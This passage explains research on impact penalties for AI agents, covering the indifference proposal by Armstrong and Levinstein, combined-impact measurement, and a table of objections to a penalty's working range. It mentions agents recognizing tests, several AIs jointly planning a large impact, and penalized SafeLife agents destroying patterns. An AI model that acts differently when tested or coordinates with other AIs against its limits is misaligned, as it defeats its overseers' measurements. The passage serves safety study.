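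Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce. This should stop AIs from planning a large impact together, since none of them would count on the others' help. It does less to prevent accidents, because an agent that ignores the other 999 would expect the server to have plenty of room. Armstrong and Levinstein call the idea a patch for one problem, and warn that a designer who keeps adding patches stops when they can't think of any more faults, which may be before the system is safe.

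A more direct solution is to measure the agents' combined impact by comparing the world with all of them running to the world with none. The designer can also limit how many may use the server at once. Both steps require someone to have authority over all the agents, which is realistic when one company runs all the copies but much less so when competing companies run them.

### Which objections leave a working range?

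The five objections affect the working range in different ways:

| Objection | Effect on the working range |
|---|---|
| Harm is too rare for the tests | Narrows the part that tests can support |
| Tests differ from use | Moves one or both limits; may leave no range if the tests omit a harmful plan |
| The agent recognizes tests | Usually narrows it, because the true lower limit is above the measured one |
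| The penalty measures the wrong thing | Leaves no range for harms that it misses or ranks wrongly |
| Many agents act at once | Narrows it if harms add up; leaves no range if each agent's measured impact is zero |

If the range is narrower in real use than in tests, or has shifted, a designer can respond with more tests, a higher λ and surveillance after release. These measures work best when the range is wide. The robot with the vase has a range ratio of 81, so a designer could set λ at ten times the measured lower limit and still be below the upper limit. One SafeLife task has a ratio of only 1.3, so a small error in either limit could put λ outside the range.

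Raising λ doesn't help when the penalty is wrong and can do damage, as it did when penalized SafeLife agents destroyed patterns that other agents left alone. Instead, the designer has to change the measure of impact, the baseline or the set of available actions, and then find the working range again, because the old range applied to a different penalty.
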